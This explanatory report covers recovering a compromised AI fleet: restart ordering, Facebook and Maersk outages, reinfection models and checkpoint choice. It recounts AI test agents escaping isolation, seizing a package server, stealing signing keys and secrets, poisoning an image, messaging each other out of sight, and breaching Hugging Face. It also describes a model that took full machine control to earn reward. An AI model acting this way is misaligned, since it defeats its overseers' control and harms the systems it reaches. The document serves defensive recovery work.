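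It helps to make the first response less disruptive and easier to authorise. One person on duty could have authority to block outgoing traffic and revoke credentials for an hour, while two holders decide whether to use the reset triggers on part of the fleet. Disks should be rewritten only after someone has copied the evidence, since rewriting destroys both that evidence and any legitimate work that isn't in the backup.

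### Rehearsals

TechTarget recommends rehearsing the restoration of the whole system, checking that models produce the expected outputs and recording how long each step takes. Rehearsals can also reveal faults that inspecting the core would not. A technician who tried to use the Windows recovery environment in October 2025 would have noticed within a minute that the keyboard did not work. If the cryptographers' trustees had decrypted a test message shortly before voting began, they might have discovered that a key was missing in time to replace it.

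For an AI fleet, a useful rehearsal would start without warning, with one or two key holders unavailable, and restore at least one server of each type in the isolated environment. Staff should use a copy of the core and erase the copy afterwards, because connecting the original to a suspect machine could compromise it. They should also practise cancelling a false alarm and returning to an older release, since both require approvals they rarely use.

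## Restarting a fleet in the right order

A team can rehearse restoring one server of every type and still be unable to restart the fleet, because the services on those servers depend on each other. An administrator needs the directory, the database of the company's accounts and permissions, to log in. The directory depends on the network. If the network has stopped, someone has to log in to its equipment to restart it, and the equipment checks that login against the directory. This circular dependency is harmless on an ordinary day, when an engineer restarts one service while the others are running, but after a widespread compromise they may all be down.

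### Finding an order

An operator can draw each service as a point, with an arrow from A to B if B can't start until A is running. They can then find a starting order by starting every service that has no incoming arrow, erasing those services and their outgoing arrows, and repeating. If services remain and each still has an incoming arrow, they contain at least one cycle, and no order will work.

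The core breaks a dependency cycle with a temporary substitute for one of the services in it. The substitute only has to get the next service started, but it can't depend on anything in the fleet. For example, a stored list of network addresses can replace the server that normally looks them up.

Here is a small AI fleet, with invented restoration times.

| Service | What it does | What it needs to start | Hours to restore |
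|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Issues certificates that prove who a person or program is | Time, secrets, scheduler | 2 |
| Time | Keeps the machines' clocks in agreement | Identity | 0.5 |
| Secrets | Supplies passwords and keys | Identity | 1 |
| Package registry | Stores approved software | Identity, secrets | 2 |
| Cluster scheduler | Assigns programs to machines | Identity, package registry | 1 |
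| Weight store | Holds the models' weights | Secrets, scheduler | 6 |
| Inference | Runs the models | Package registry, scheduler, weight store | 1 |
| Agents | Use the models and tools to do tasks | Identity, secrets, inference | 2 |

The services in this fleet depend on each other, so none of them can start first. The identity service needs the correct time to tell whether certificates have expired, but a machine shouldn't accept the time from a server it can't identify. The secrets service stores the identity service's signing key and releases it only to programs whose identity has been verified. The identity service also runs on the cluster like any other program, so it needs the scheduler, which needs the identity service.

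Every dependency cycle includes the identity service, so a temporary substitute for that one service is enough to break them all. The operator prepares a small program in the core that has its own signing key and clock and issues certificates valid for a day. If the program takes an hour to set up, the restart can proceed as follows.

1. Time is ready after 1.5 hours and secrets after 2.
2. The package registry is ready after 4 hours and the scheduler after 5.
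3. The permanent identity service is ready after 7 hours and the weight store after 11.
4. Inference is ready after 12 hours and the agents after 14.

A service's finishing time is its own restoration time plus the latest finishing time among the services it needs. Halving the work on the weight store would save three hours, but halving the work on the permanent identity service would save no time because the agents would still be waiting for inference.

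Once the permanent identity service works, the operator replaces the temporary certificates, shuts down the substitute and revokes its key. If another service then fails, it had an unrecorded dependency on the substitute. Leaving the substitute running would hide that dependency and give an attacker a second place to obtain certificates.

A company that uses agents to repair its scheduler has another circular dependency. The agents depend on inference, which depends on the weight store, which depends on the scheduler. The temporary identity service doesn't break this cycle. The simplest substitute for the agents is an engineer with written instructions, provided that engineers still practise these repairs.

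### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook and its other services, including WhatsApp and Instagram, went down at about 11:39 a.m. US Eastern time and returned that evening, according to Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* Facebook (2021) explained that a maintenance command meant to assess capacity had disconnected all its data centres from each other. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug.

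Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, were still working at smaller sites. But each site was set up to withdraw its name servers from the internet if it couldn't reach the data centres, since that failure usually meant the site's own connection was faulty. Every site withdrew its name servers at once, which also stopped many of the tools engineers would have used to fix the problem.

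The separate emergency network was also down, so engineers had to go to the data centres. Security measures against intruders slowed them down both in entering the buildings and in working on the equipment. *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* (2021), a networking blog post, relays reports from Twitter that some employees couldn't enter buildings because the doors couldn't reach the login servers. Those reports are consistent with Facebook's own account, but are weaker evidence.

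Facebook's data centres were still at risk after they were reconnected. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded caches, which store recent answers to reduce the load on databases. Bill Woodcock of the Packet Clearing House, an internet infrastructure organisation, told Krebs on Security (2021) that stray name lookups rose 40 per cent worldwide as devices kept trying to find Facebook's addresses. A restored service can therefore receive more requests than it did before it failed. Facebook brought its services back gradually, using experience from earlier drills, and had no further system-wide failures.

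Facebook considers the slower recovery an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security. That is reasonable for a rare accident, but a core's operators need at least one way into the building and the equipment that doesn't depend on the company's login servers. Local accounts and mechanical keys, held by two people, would be enough.

### Finding cycles before an outage

Meta, Facebook's parent company, tests for such cycles with a tool called BellJar (Meta, 2022). BellJar starts with empty machines and blocks all their connections, even those between programs on the same machine. A service's engineers then list the few other services that its recovery may use. BellJar runs their written recovery steps, and the service passes if it becomes healthy. Engineers can repeat the test on every new version of the service before releasing it.

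Blocking everything first catches dependencies that nobody thought to test. At Meta, routine Python upgrades had made recovery tools depend on obscure services, and authorisation checks had made emergency tools depend on the company's web front end. Combining the results from many services gives a graph of what each needs to recover, which differs from the graph Meta gets by tracing requests in normal operation. One likely reason is that a running service can use stored answers for a long time without contacting the service that supplied them.

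Such tests are also worthwhile for ordinary outages. *Untangling Dependencies @ Scale*, by Meta engineers, reports that incidents caused by dependencies take twice as long to resolve as others. Atlassian, a software company, found and removed hundreds of critical risks in a similar project.

Meta has used a temporary substitute in a real incident. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that depended on a data store which, by mistake, ran under that same scheduler. A bug made the scheduler stop programs it should have left running, including the store, and then the scheduler failed too. Engineers couldn't undo the faulty change in the normal way because that required a working scheduler. They started a copy of the scheduler by hand in a "recovery container", with the faulty code switched off, and this copy restarted everything else. They then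 reversed the change and removed the container. The engineers could trust their machines and their stored copy of the scheduler, but after an attack they couldn't have trusted either.

BellJar tests one service at a time. To test many together, Meta (2026) cut the power to whole regions, each a group of neighbouring data centres. It began with new regions and replicas, and eventually switched off large regions that ran storage and AI workloads. The tests showed that the signals used to shut services down when power fails also stopped the services coordinating the shutdown, so some programs never received a signal. Meta now lets the coordinating services ignore these signals. It also keeps a recovery kit that can start the scheduler's own services if the tests missed a dependency cycle. The rest of Meta's fleet stayed up throughout, so even these tests don't show that the company could restart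 everything at once.

### Maersk and the surviving directory

Maersk had no substitute ready for its network directory when NotPetya reached it in 2017. About 150 domain controllers held copies of the directory, and each could be restored from the others. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) notes that Maersk had never planned for losing all of them together. Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology, explains in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that an administrator with access to the whole network had logged in to the first infected server the day before. The malware stole the administrator's credential and infected 55,000 user devices and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. The 150 copies protected Maersk against broken disks but not against this attack, because all of them accepted the same stolen credential.

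Maersk had backups of most individual servers but no easy way to recover its logistics data without a directory. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports that the index of the backups was also on an infected server. A trusted core should therefore hold both the directory and the backup index.

Accounts differ on where the one surviving controller was. Steinberg and colleagues, drawing on press reports, place it in Ghana. They say the connection there was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and a colleague flew it to Britain. Banks says the controller was in Lagos, Nigeria, and that the company's jet collected it. Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the attack, also says Lagos in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. Banks led the recovery, so Lagos is probably right. In both versions,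 a power cut had saved the controller.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, Maersk retrieved the drive and designed a new Windows installation in the first three days, then rebuilt the directory between days four and nine. Powell thinks a company should aim to restore its directory within 24 hours, because it can't repair anything else until the directory is back. An offline copy would have saved Maersk at most those first three days, so staff would also have had to practise the rebuilding to meet Powell's target.

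Distributing the new Windows installation caused another delay. Banks wanted to send it to offices on USB sticks, but shops didn't have enough. Maersk instead sent the files over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to those companies' local offices, where people copied them to sticks. Steinberg and colleagues report that Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, with ports coming back before booking systems, but needed nearly two months for a full recovery. Banks puts the full recovery at three months and estimates that the surviving directory saved up to four weeks.

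### Restarting a power grid under attack

Large power stations usually need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, and they normally take it from the grid. After a blackout, operators therefore begin with a generator that can start without outside power. This generator, which has the same role as a core, supplies one part of the grid, and that part then helps to start the next. Engineers call this process a black start and call the power's route a crank path.

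DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent four years studying how to restore a power grid during a cyberattack. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes the programme, RADICS, which ran seven exercises between 2017 and 2020. Volunteers from utilities tried to restore power on a small working grid while a team of testers attacked it. In one exercise, described by Defense One (2018), only one utility was still operating, and the volunteers had to extend its power to a critical site one substation at a time, so the restoration depended on keeping that utility running and free of malware.

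Later exercises restored several parts of the grid in parallel. Information Trust Institute's *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* (2020) reports that by the sixth exercise, three utilities each had to restart their own crank path and then join up, while still under attack. The alternating current on both sides of a connection has to rise and fall in step, or joining them can damage equipment. An AI fleet could also restart in separate clusters. A compromise that survived in one cluster would stay there until the operator connected that cluster to the others, so staff could check for compromise before making the connection.

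Walter Weiss, who ran RADICS, points out that an attacked grid's controls may show that a substation has power when it doesn't, so nobody tries to restore it. The teams therefore needed measurements that didn't come from the grid's own controllers. One sensor picked up a controller's radio emissions from a distance and compared them with those the controller emits when running its normal software. For AI servers, electricity meters and network switches outside the fleet could provide a similar check. The programme also built isolated emergency networks so responders could communicate without the compromised one.

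RADICS aimed to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider. In the last exercise, utility and National Guard personnel operated its tools without the researchers in charge, which is good evidence that outsiders could use them. DARPA reports that the tools caught threats on the test grid, but gives no restoration times. T&D World noted that utilities had never attempted a joint black start after a real cyberattack.

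### Restoring ten thousand machines

Even in the right order, restoring a large fleet takes time. Suppose a core has to restore 10,000 machines in batches of 50, and each batch takes 30 minutes. The 200 batches would take 100 hours.

Restored machines could help. If each one restores another machine in every later round, while the core continues with 50 of its own, the total after n rounds is

50 × (2ⁿ − 1).

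That gives 6,350 machines after seven rounds and enough capacity for 12,750 after eight, so the whole fleet is running again in four hours. The final round starts 3,650 machines. If each draws 10 kilowatts under load, they add about 36 megawatts, so the power supply may force a slower pace, as it did at Facebook.

Spreading restoration enlarges the trusted computing base, because restored machines go on to restore others. When the core restores every machine itself, a bad machine has no chance to compromise others by restoring them. With spreading restoration, a bad machine restored in the third round can compromise another in the fourth, and the number of bad machines can double each round after that. By the eighth round, it can account for up to 2⁵ = 32 bad machines, including itself. One restored in the first round could account for up to 128.

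A compromise is to let only the first 500 restored machines help.

| Method | Time | Most machines one bad machine can account for |
|---|---|---|
| Core restores everything | 100 hours | 1 |
| Core restores 500 helpers, which restore the rest with it | 14 hours | 19 |
| Every restored machine helps | 4 hours | 128 |

These figures assume that a helper controls what it installs. If the target machine has protected early-boot code that checks the core's signature, as in CIDER, a bad helper can delay a repair but can't substitute malicious software. Helpers can then supply copies quite safely, as long as only the core approves software and issues credentials. Older machines without this check would be better left to the core.

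### Checking each machine before it helps

The core can also require an attestation from each restored machine before letting it restore others. The core has to check these attestations itself, since a compromised machine could approve others it had compromised. Even the last round requires only about two checks a second, so this adds little work.

Suppose 1 per cent of restorations fail and leave a machine compromised, and a compromised machine compromises every machine it restores. If the core restores everything, about 100 of the 10,000 machines end up compromised. If restored machines help restore others without any checks, the expected number is about 380. If attestation catches 95 per cent of failed restorations before those machines can help, but misses every machine compromised by the remaining 5 per cent, the number falls to about 20. Letting restored machines help could therefore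 be faster than restoring everything from the core and, with good checks, leave fewer machines compromised than an unchecked core would.

This depends heavily on which failures attestation can detect. It can reveal that a machine started the wrong operating system, but it misses break-ins after startup, poisoned agent memories, malicious code in the approved software, and altered firmware on a network card or accelerator that the boot sequence doesn't hash. If most failures are the kinds it misses, the 95 per cent figure is far too high.

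Early mistakes spread furthest, so the best time for a closer inspection is near the beginning. After the third round, only 350 machines have been restored. The operator could pause there for two hours and compare the machines' power use and network traffic with readings from outside the fleet. Even with this pause, the whole restoration would take only six hours.

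## Stopping the compromise from returning

A fleet can restart in a few hours only if its machines stay clean after the core restores them. Until every server is restored, the clean ones share a network with compromised ones, and an attacker who has broken into a server before knows how to do it again.

A compromise can return in four main ways.

| Route back | Why a reinstall doesn't close it | What closes it |
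|---|---|---|
| A surviving foothold | The attacker's program is somewhere the reinstall doesn't reach, such as a network card's firmware or another server | Isolating and rebuilding everything the attacker could have changed |
| A stolen key | The key still works on the new installation | Revoking the key and everything signed with it |
| An unrepaired flaw | The clean software contains the same flaw | Patching the flaw, or removing the vulnerable component |
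| A poisoned image | The reinstall copies the attacker's software from a store the operator trusts | Checking the image against a hash kept in the core |

In July 2026, an unrepaired flaw, stolen key material and a poisoned image all affected the same rebuilt server at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's first recovery

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Some of the agents took control of the internal package server that supplied their software. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what followed, with dates.

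| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a test and advise that it doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff find an unauthorised account and plugins on the server. They take it offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 6 July | A rebuilt server comes online |
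| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 9 July | Agents substitute their own image for a trusted one in the server's cache |
| 13 July | Agents steal the key the server uses to sign administrators' credentials |
| 19 July | Agents based on a different model find leftover key material and regain administrator access |

The rebuilt server was online about five and a half hours after staff opened a security incident. Staff had blocked the flaw the agents used in June and stopped giving new workloads the shared password that had helped them. But agents reached the internet less than two days later, then exploited a separate flaw that nobody had known about.

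Patching could not have prevented this, because no patch existed for an unknown flaw. The agents were in effect the attackers, and resuming the tests gave them another twelve days to look for a way in. They had also been using the server to leave each other messages, so one agent's discovery could help the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the response did not recognize the significance of these messages at the time. By the end of 8 July, agents had started a new message board on the rebuilt server.

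### Keys that outlive a rebuild

Earlier activity had left key material, and code for using it, in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. With these, the agents that regained access on 19 July could create a new administrator credential whenever they wanted, without needing a hidden program on the server.

A stolen signing key also defeats a rule that admits only credentials issued after a cutoff time, because the thief can put today's date on a forgery. The operator therefore has to replace the signing key, and the core has to check which key signed each credential. Deleting the leftover copy is not enough, because other copies may exist. OpenAI's investigators found that agents had also sent a signing key to an outside site.

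The operator should revoke old keys at once but wait to issue new ones until the service that creates them is clean. Otherwise the attacker can steal the replacements too. Keys for outside services need to be revoked separately. If a server holds a password for a website that stores the company's code, the website will still accept that password after the server is wiped.

The operator may have many keys to replace. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Replacing that many by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 80 hours. The operator would also need to check the monitoring tool before relying on it to detect the attacker's return.

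Short-lived keys reduce the damage from a theft that nobody notices. If the package server had changed its signing key every day and rejected the old ones, a key stolen on 13 July would have been useless by 19 July. Some of the server's credentials lasted much longer. On 9 July it issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year, although attempts to gain administrator access that day failed.

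### Poisoned images

The image that agents substituted on 9 July was a container image, a package holding a program and the files it needs to run. The server stored it under the name of a trusted image, so any machine that requested the trusted image could have received the agents' version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine received it.

During a recovery, thousands of machines might request the same image within a few hours. If the image were poisoned, each repair would install the attacker's software.

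Requesting the image by hash instead of by name prevents a compromised cache from supplying a tampered image. If each machine's early-boot code checks the download's hash against one signed by the core, the cache can at worst delay the repair.

### OpenAI's second recovery

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Early the next day they shut down six groups of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 software repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts.

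Removing 22 accounts is sufficient only if there are no others, so OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began a full rebuild of the surrounding cluster, the database and the storage. Staff initially blocked all outgoing traffic from the test workloads, and later removed the package server from that environment. They also locked down saved checkpoints of the model mainly responsible and of related models.

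This recovery was much better than the one on 5 July, mainly because OpenAI stopped the agents and treated everything they might have reached as suspect. It was also far more disruptive. An operator who wants to resume work within two days will be tempted to repair only the server that failed, especially if the rest of the fleet seems healthy.

### When inspection can't settle the question

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test. They left pieces of test code across its systems. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, reports for the security training organisation SANS that staff couldn't tell this code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images.

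The figure is probably reliable because Hugging Face's response team reviewed the post-mortem. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which summarises the same document, adds that staff rebuilt a system whenever they were in doubt.

Rebuilding every suspicious server was a sensible rule. Suppose 50 servers contain real rootkits and an inspector recognises each one 99 per cent of the time. The chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Rebuilding them all wastes some work on harmless servers but avoids relying on 50 correct judgements.

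The images used for recovery must be free of tampering. Hugging Face checked its container images and published packages and found no tampering. It also tightened the rules on what could run on its clusters and began replacing keys beyond those it knew the agents had taken.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists immutable infrastructure and mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked. With immutable infrastructure, staff never modify a running server. They replace it with a new one built from a stored image, so they practise part of a recovery with every software update.

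The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, also recommends rebuilding from known-good images rather than reconstructing steps that an AI attacker may have hallucinated. This is good advice for deciding which machines to rebuild, but Hugging Face still had to find out how the agents got in, or it would have rebuilt its servers with the same flaw. It used an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

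### Why isolation comes before repair

A simple model of epidemics shows what happens when an operator repairs machines without isolating them. Let i be the share of machines that are infected. Each infected machine would infect β others per hour if all the others were clean. Since only a share 1 − i is clean, new infections add βi(1 − i) to the infected share each hour. If the operator repairs a fraction ρ of the infected machines per hour, repairs subtract ρi. The infected share therefore changes at the rate

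di/dt = βi(1 − i) − ρi.

The infected share stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at i = 1 − ρ/β if β is larger than ρ. With β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1 per hour, it settles at 80 per cent. In a fleet of 2,000 servers, 1,600 would stay infected. The operator would repair 160 servers an hour while the attacker infected another 160.

To end the infection by repair alone, the operator would need to raise ρ above 0.5, which means repairing machines within two hours of infection on average. The operator can instead reduce β by blocking traffic between machines. In the table, ρ stays at 0.1 and 80 per cent of the fleet is infected at the start.

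| β per hour | Infected share in the long run | Time to fall from 80% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | Never |
| 0.2 | 50% | Never |
| 0.1 | 0% | 41 days |
| 0.05 | 0% | 76 hours |
| 0 | 0% | 44 hours |

Partial isolation can therefore fail to remove the compromise. Cutting β from 0.5 to 0.2 blocks 60 per cent of the attacker's attempts, but half the fleet stays infected. Cutting it to 0.05 works almost as well as complete isolation.

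In the model, the operator can repair more machines per hour when more are infected, but a real core has a fixed capacity. If it restores 100 servers an hour in a fully infected fleet of 2,000, with β = 0.5, progress stops when about 225 are clean, because the infected servers then reinfect 100 an hour. The same core could have cleared the infection without isolating anything if the operator had noticed the attack while fewer than 225 servers were infected and had known which ones they were, but few operators will meet both conditions.

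Isolated machines can stay connected to the core. The operator can set the network switches to let each machine communicate with the core but not with its neighbours, as long as the operator still controls the switches.

### How fast a real worm spread

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, measured how far the University of Toronto's prototype worm spread in a closed test network of 33 machines. Over 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8 per cent of the network. Because the worm could alter its own logs, the researchers also probed the machines directly to confirm the infections.

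The attack that Guan and colleagues describe took about five days to reach half the network. In the epidemic model, starting from one infected machine, that corresponds to an infection rate (β) of about 0.03 per hour. Repairing a tenth of the infected machines each hour would be more than enough to stop it, even without isolation. NotPetya spread through Maersk's network within minutes, so no repair process could have kept up. An operator who doesn't yet know how fast an attack spreads should assume it is the faster kind.

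The experiment also shows where the model goes wrong. With β at 0.03, the model predicts that infections will accelerate at first and reach about 80 per cent of machines after seven days. The measured spread was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the worm reached machines that were harder to break into. The model treats all machines as equally vulnerable.

It also assumes that every machine can reach every other. That was true of the test network, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Every machine had at least one deliberately planted flaw, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Dividing a network into segments would limit the spread considerably. But the prototype made no attempt to hide, and faster hardware would speed up later versions.

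Some of the model's other simplifications matter more for recovery:

- It treats repaired machines as being as vulnerable as before. A patch could make them immune, at least to a worm that depends on one flaw.
- It describes averages, so it can't represent the last few infections well. If one server out of two thousand remains infected when isolation ends, and β is 0.5, half the fleet could be infected again in about 15 hours.
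- It assumes that infections come only from other infected machines. An attacker with a stolen password can break in from outside. If such an attacker takes over 1 per cent of the clean machines each hour, with ρ still at 0.1, about 9 per cent of the fleet stays infected even if the machines can't infect each other.
- It assumes that infected machines keep attacking. A careful attacker can wait until the operator has finished.

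The exact percentages therefore don't predict what would happen in any particular fleet. The case for isolating first doesn't depend on them, because an operator can't catch up with an attack that spreads faster than they can repair the damage.

### Reconnecting restored machines

Isolation has to end eventually, and ending it in stages is safer. The operator can connect a hundred restored servers to each other, keep them apart from the rest, and watch for signs of infection. If one server has a surviving worm with β = 0.5, about 80 of the hundred will be infected after 12 hours, which should be hard to miss. A worm as slow as the Toronto prototype would have infected only one or two by then, so the operator would need to watch for several days.

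A dormant foothold may do nothing during that time. Fake credentials can help catch it later. The operator leaves on each server a password that no legitimate program uses, and any attempt to use it is strong evidence of an intruder. Writing for SANS, Lee recommends this trap, arguing that AI agents can't easily tell fake credentials from real ones. That may become less true as models improve, and a fake credential won't catch an attacker who already has a real one.

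OpenAI decided separately for each workload whether to re-enable models, and imposed restrictions on networks, prompts and monitoring. Deciding workload by workload is slower than reconnecting everything at once, but if the compromise returns, the operator has fewer machines to isolate again and a better idea of where it came from.

### Restoring replicas in rotation

All of these measures begin after someone notices a compromise. Proactive recovery instead restores machines on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects them. Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov developed a well-known version for replicated systems, in which several computers (replicas) run the same service and compare their answers. A core could use it for a service that must stay trustworthy throughout a long recovery, such as the one that decides which machines may rejoin the fleet.

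Replicated systems are usually designed to tolerate up to f corrupt replicas, which may stay silent or give different answers to different computers. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) points out that such a system can survive any number of corruptions over its lifetime, as long as no more than f replicas are corrupt at once. Restoring the replicas in rotation gives an attacker less time to corrupt more than f of them.

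The system also needs enough spare replicas to keep working while some restart. According to *The Bedrock of Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2022), a survey and software platform for such systems, a service in which k replicas may be recovering at once can use

n = 3f + 2k + 1

replicas. The reason is as follows.

1. Up to f corrupt replicas may refuse to answer, and k more are restarting. The service must therefore be able to make a decision with the remaining n − f − k.
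2. Two decisions may involve different groups of that size. To stop the service from making contradictory decisions, the groups must share at least one honest replica, which won't agree to both.
3. Two groups of n − f − k replicas have at least 2(n − f − k) − n members in common, which simplifies to n − 2f − 2k.
4. Up to f of these shared members may be corrupt, so there must be at least f + 1 of them. Therefore n − 2f − 2k ≥ f + 1, which gives n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1.

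To tolerate one corrupt replica while another restarts, the service needs six replicas in total. With only five, it would have to decide with three, and two groups of three might share only one member. If that member were corrupt, it could help one group readmit a server and the other keep it out. With six, the service decides with four, and any two groups of four share at least two members, so at least one shared member is honest.

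Suppose each of the six replicas has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. Without recovery, the chance that two or more are corrupt by the end of the year is about 11 per cent. If the system restores one replica every ten minutes, so that each is restored once an hour, the chance that two are ever corrupt at the same time falls to about 1 in 50,000.

A corrupt replica might skip its scheduled restart, so something outside its control, such as an authenticated watchdog timer, must force it. The restored replica also needs new keys, and should accept a copy of the service's records only if at least f + 1 other replicas agree on it.

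If a restart takes longer than ten minutes, two replicas may be out of service at once, and a corrupt third could stop the service by refusing to answer. *Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (2008) argues that staggering the restarts isn't enough to prevent such delays. It proposes keeping a pool of standby machines and periodically moving the service onto some of them. For a core, this would also leave time to check each standby machine before it takes over.

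The calculation depends heavily on the replicas being compromised independently. If all six run identical software, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it on all of them within minutes. Rotation then restores each replica with the same flaw, and the attacker breaks in again. If the chance of somebody finding such a flaw in a year is 10 per cent, the chance of losing the whole service that year is also about 10 per cent, however often the replicas restart.

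The replicas should therefore differ in their operating systems, processors and network cards, and ideally in the program they run. They should also have different administrator passwords and be in different buildings. But six different programs need six sets of build checks and proofs, which conflicts with keeping the core small. A reasonable middle ground is to run one small, proven program on several different systems, since flaws are more likely in the unproven software and hardware around it.

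Voting is too expensive for most of the fleet, where each server does different work, but those servers can still be restored on a schedule. Rebuilding 67 of the 2,000 servers a day would cover the fleet in a month and remove an intruder hiding on a single server's disk. It would have almost no effect on a fast worm, because each server would be repaired an average of only about 0.0014 times per hour.

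## Restoring model weights and agent memory

Rebuilding a server removes an intruder's programs from its disk, but the server then loads a model and an agent's memories. If the intruder has tampered with either, the clean software will carry out the intruder's instructions. An operator may therefore need to restore the model weights and memories as well as the software.

| Part | What it is | What an attacker could do |
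|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that determine most of a model's behaviour | Train in a hidden behaviour |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for one task | The same, in a much smaller file |
| Training data | The examples a model learns from | Plant examples that corrupt the next model |
| Prompts | Standing instructions the model reads before every task | Add an instruction |
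| Tool permissions | The list of what an agent may do | Let it send money or delete files |
| Retrieval data | Documents the service searches for answers | Insert a false document |
| Agent memory | Notes from past tasks, unfinished jobs and scheduled actions | Leave a note that takes effect weeks later |

Some of these parts can be dangerous even if nobody has tampered with them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, gives the example of a stored credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse.

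The parts must also be compatible with each other. An adapter holds numbers that the service adds to one particular set of weights, so it may work badly with an older set. For each version of the service, the core should store a single signed list with the hashes of all the parts that ran together.

These hashes can't show that the parts were sound when the company stored them. If an attacker planted bad training examples in May and the company stored the finished weights on 1 June, the hash will still match in July. The company therefore has to work out which stored version predates the compromise.

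### Choosing a checkpoint

Companies save checkpoints, copies of a model's weights at one moment, throughout training. An older checkpoint is less likely to be corrupt, but restoring it discards more work. If the operator restores a checkpoint that is a days old, the expected cost is

c × a + L × S(a),

where c is the cost of losing a day's work, L is the loss if the restored checkpoint turns out to be corrupt, and S(a) is the probability that the compromise began more than a days ago.

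Suppose a day's work is worth $1 million and restoring a corrupt checkpoint would cost $100 million. The operator knows the current weights are corrupt, and thinks the chance that the compromise happened before a given date halves for each week earlier that date is.

| Age of checkpoint | Work lost | Chance it is corrupt | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | $0 | 100% | $100 million |
| 1 week | $7 million | 50% | $57 million |
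| 2 weeks | $14 million | 25% | $39 million |
| 3 weeks | $21 million | 12.5% | $33.5 million |
| 4 weeks | $28 million | 6.3% | $34.3 million |
| 8 weeks | $56 million | 0.4% | $56.4 million |

The three-week-old checkpoint is the best choice here, despite a one in eight chance that it is corrupt. If a corrupt model could do $1 billion of damage, a seven-week-old checkpoint would be best.

Better evidence about when the compromise began can save money. If logs the attacker couldn't reach show that it began less than two weeks ago, the two-week-old checkpoint is safe from it. Restoring that checkpoint costs $14 million, which saves $19.5 million. The operator may also recover some lost work by repeating the training on data from a trusted source, in which case c is mostly the cost of computing time and delay.

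The first alarm is a poor guide to when a compromise began. OpenAI staff discovered the compromise of the package server in early July 2026, but the earliest file that investigators traced to an agent there dates from 20 April.

A model can also develop bad behaviour gradually, without anyone tampering with its weights. OpenAI trained the model mainly responsible during a period when its agents could use the unauthorised message board and reach the internet. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool for doing so. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the model's recorded reasoning and found that this kind of probing had become more common over a training run. An earlier checkpoint from such a run would probably show less of this behaviour, but it may never have been entirely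 absent.

### Following the lineage forwards

Restoring an older checkpoint repairs only that model, and the corrupt version may already have been used to make others. A model's lineage is the record of which data, checkpoints and other models were used to make it. An operator can also trace lineage forwards to look for models made from the corrupt version.

Suppose version 5 of a model is corrupt. The company has since used it to make several other things:

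- version 6, which continues the training of version 5
- an adapter for customer support, trained on top of version 6
- a small, cheap model that learned by imitating version 6, a process called distillation
- 50,000 programming exercises written by version 6
- a coding model trained on those exercises
- a script written by version 6 that prepares data for every new model.

Restoring version 4 leaves the last four of these in service. If the company then trains a new version 5 on the same exercises, the corruption may return through the data.

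To find everything at risk, the operator marks the corrupt version, then marks everything made from a marked item, and repeats until there is nothing new to mark. A marked item isn't necessarily corrupt, so reviewers can read the script, for example, and keep it if they find nothing wrong. The 50,000 exercises are much harder to clear, because training data can pass on a trait that no reader would notice.

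### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download.

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
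3. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 examples.
4. They train a "student" model on these examples, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

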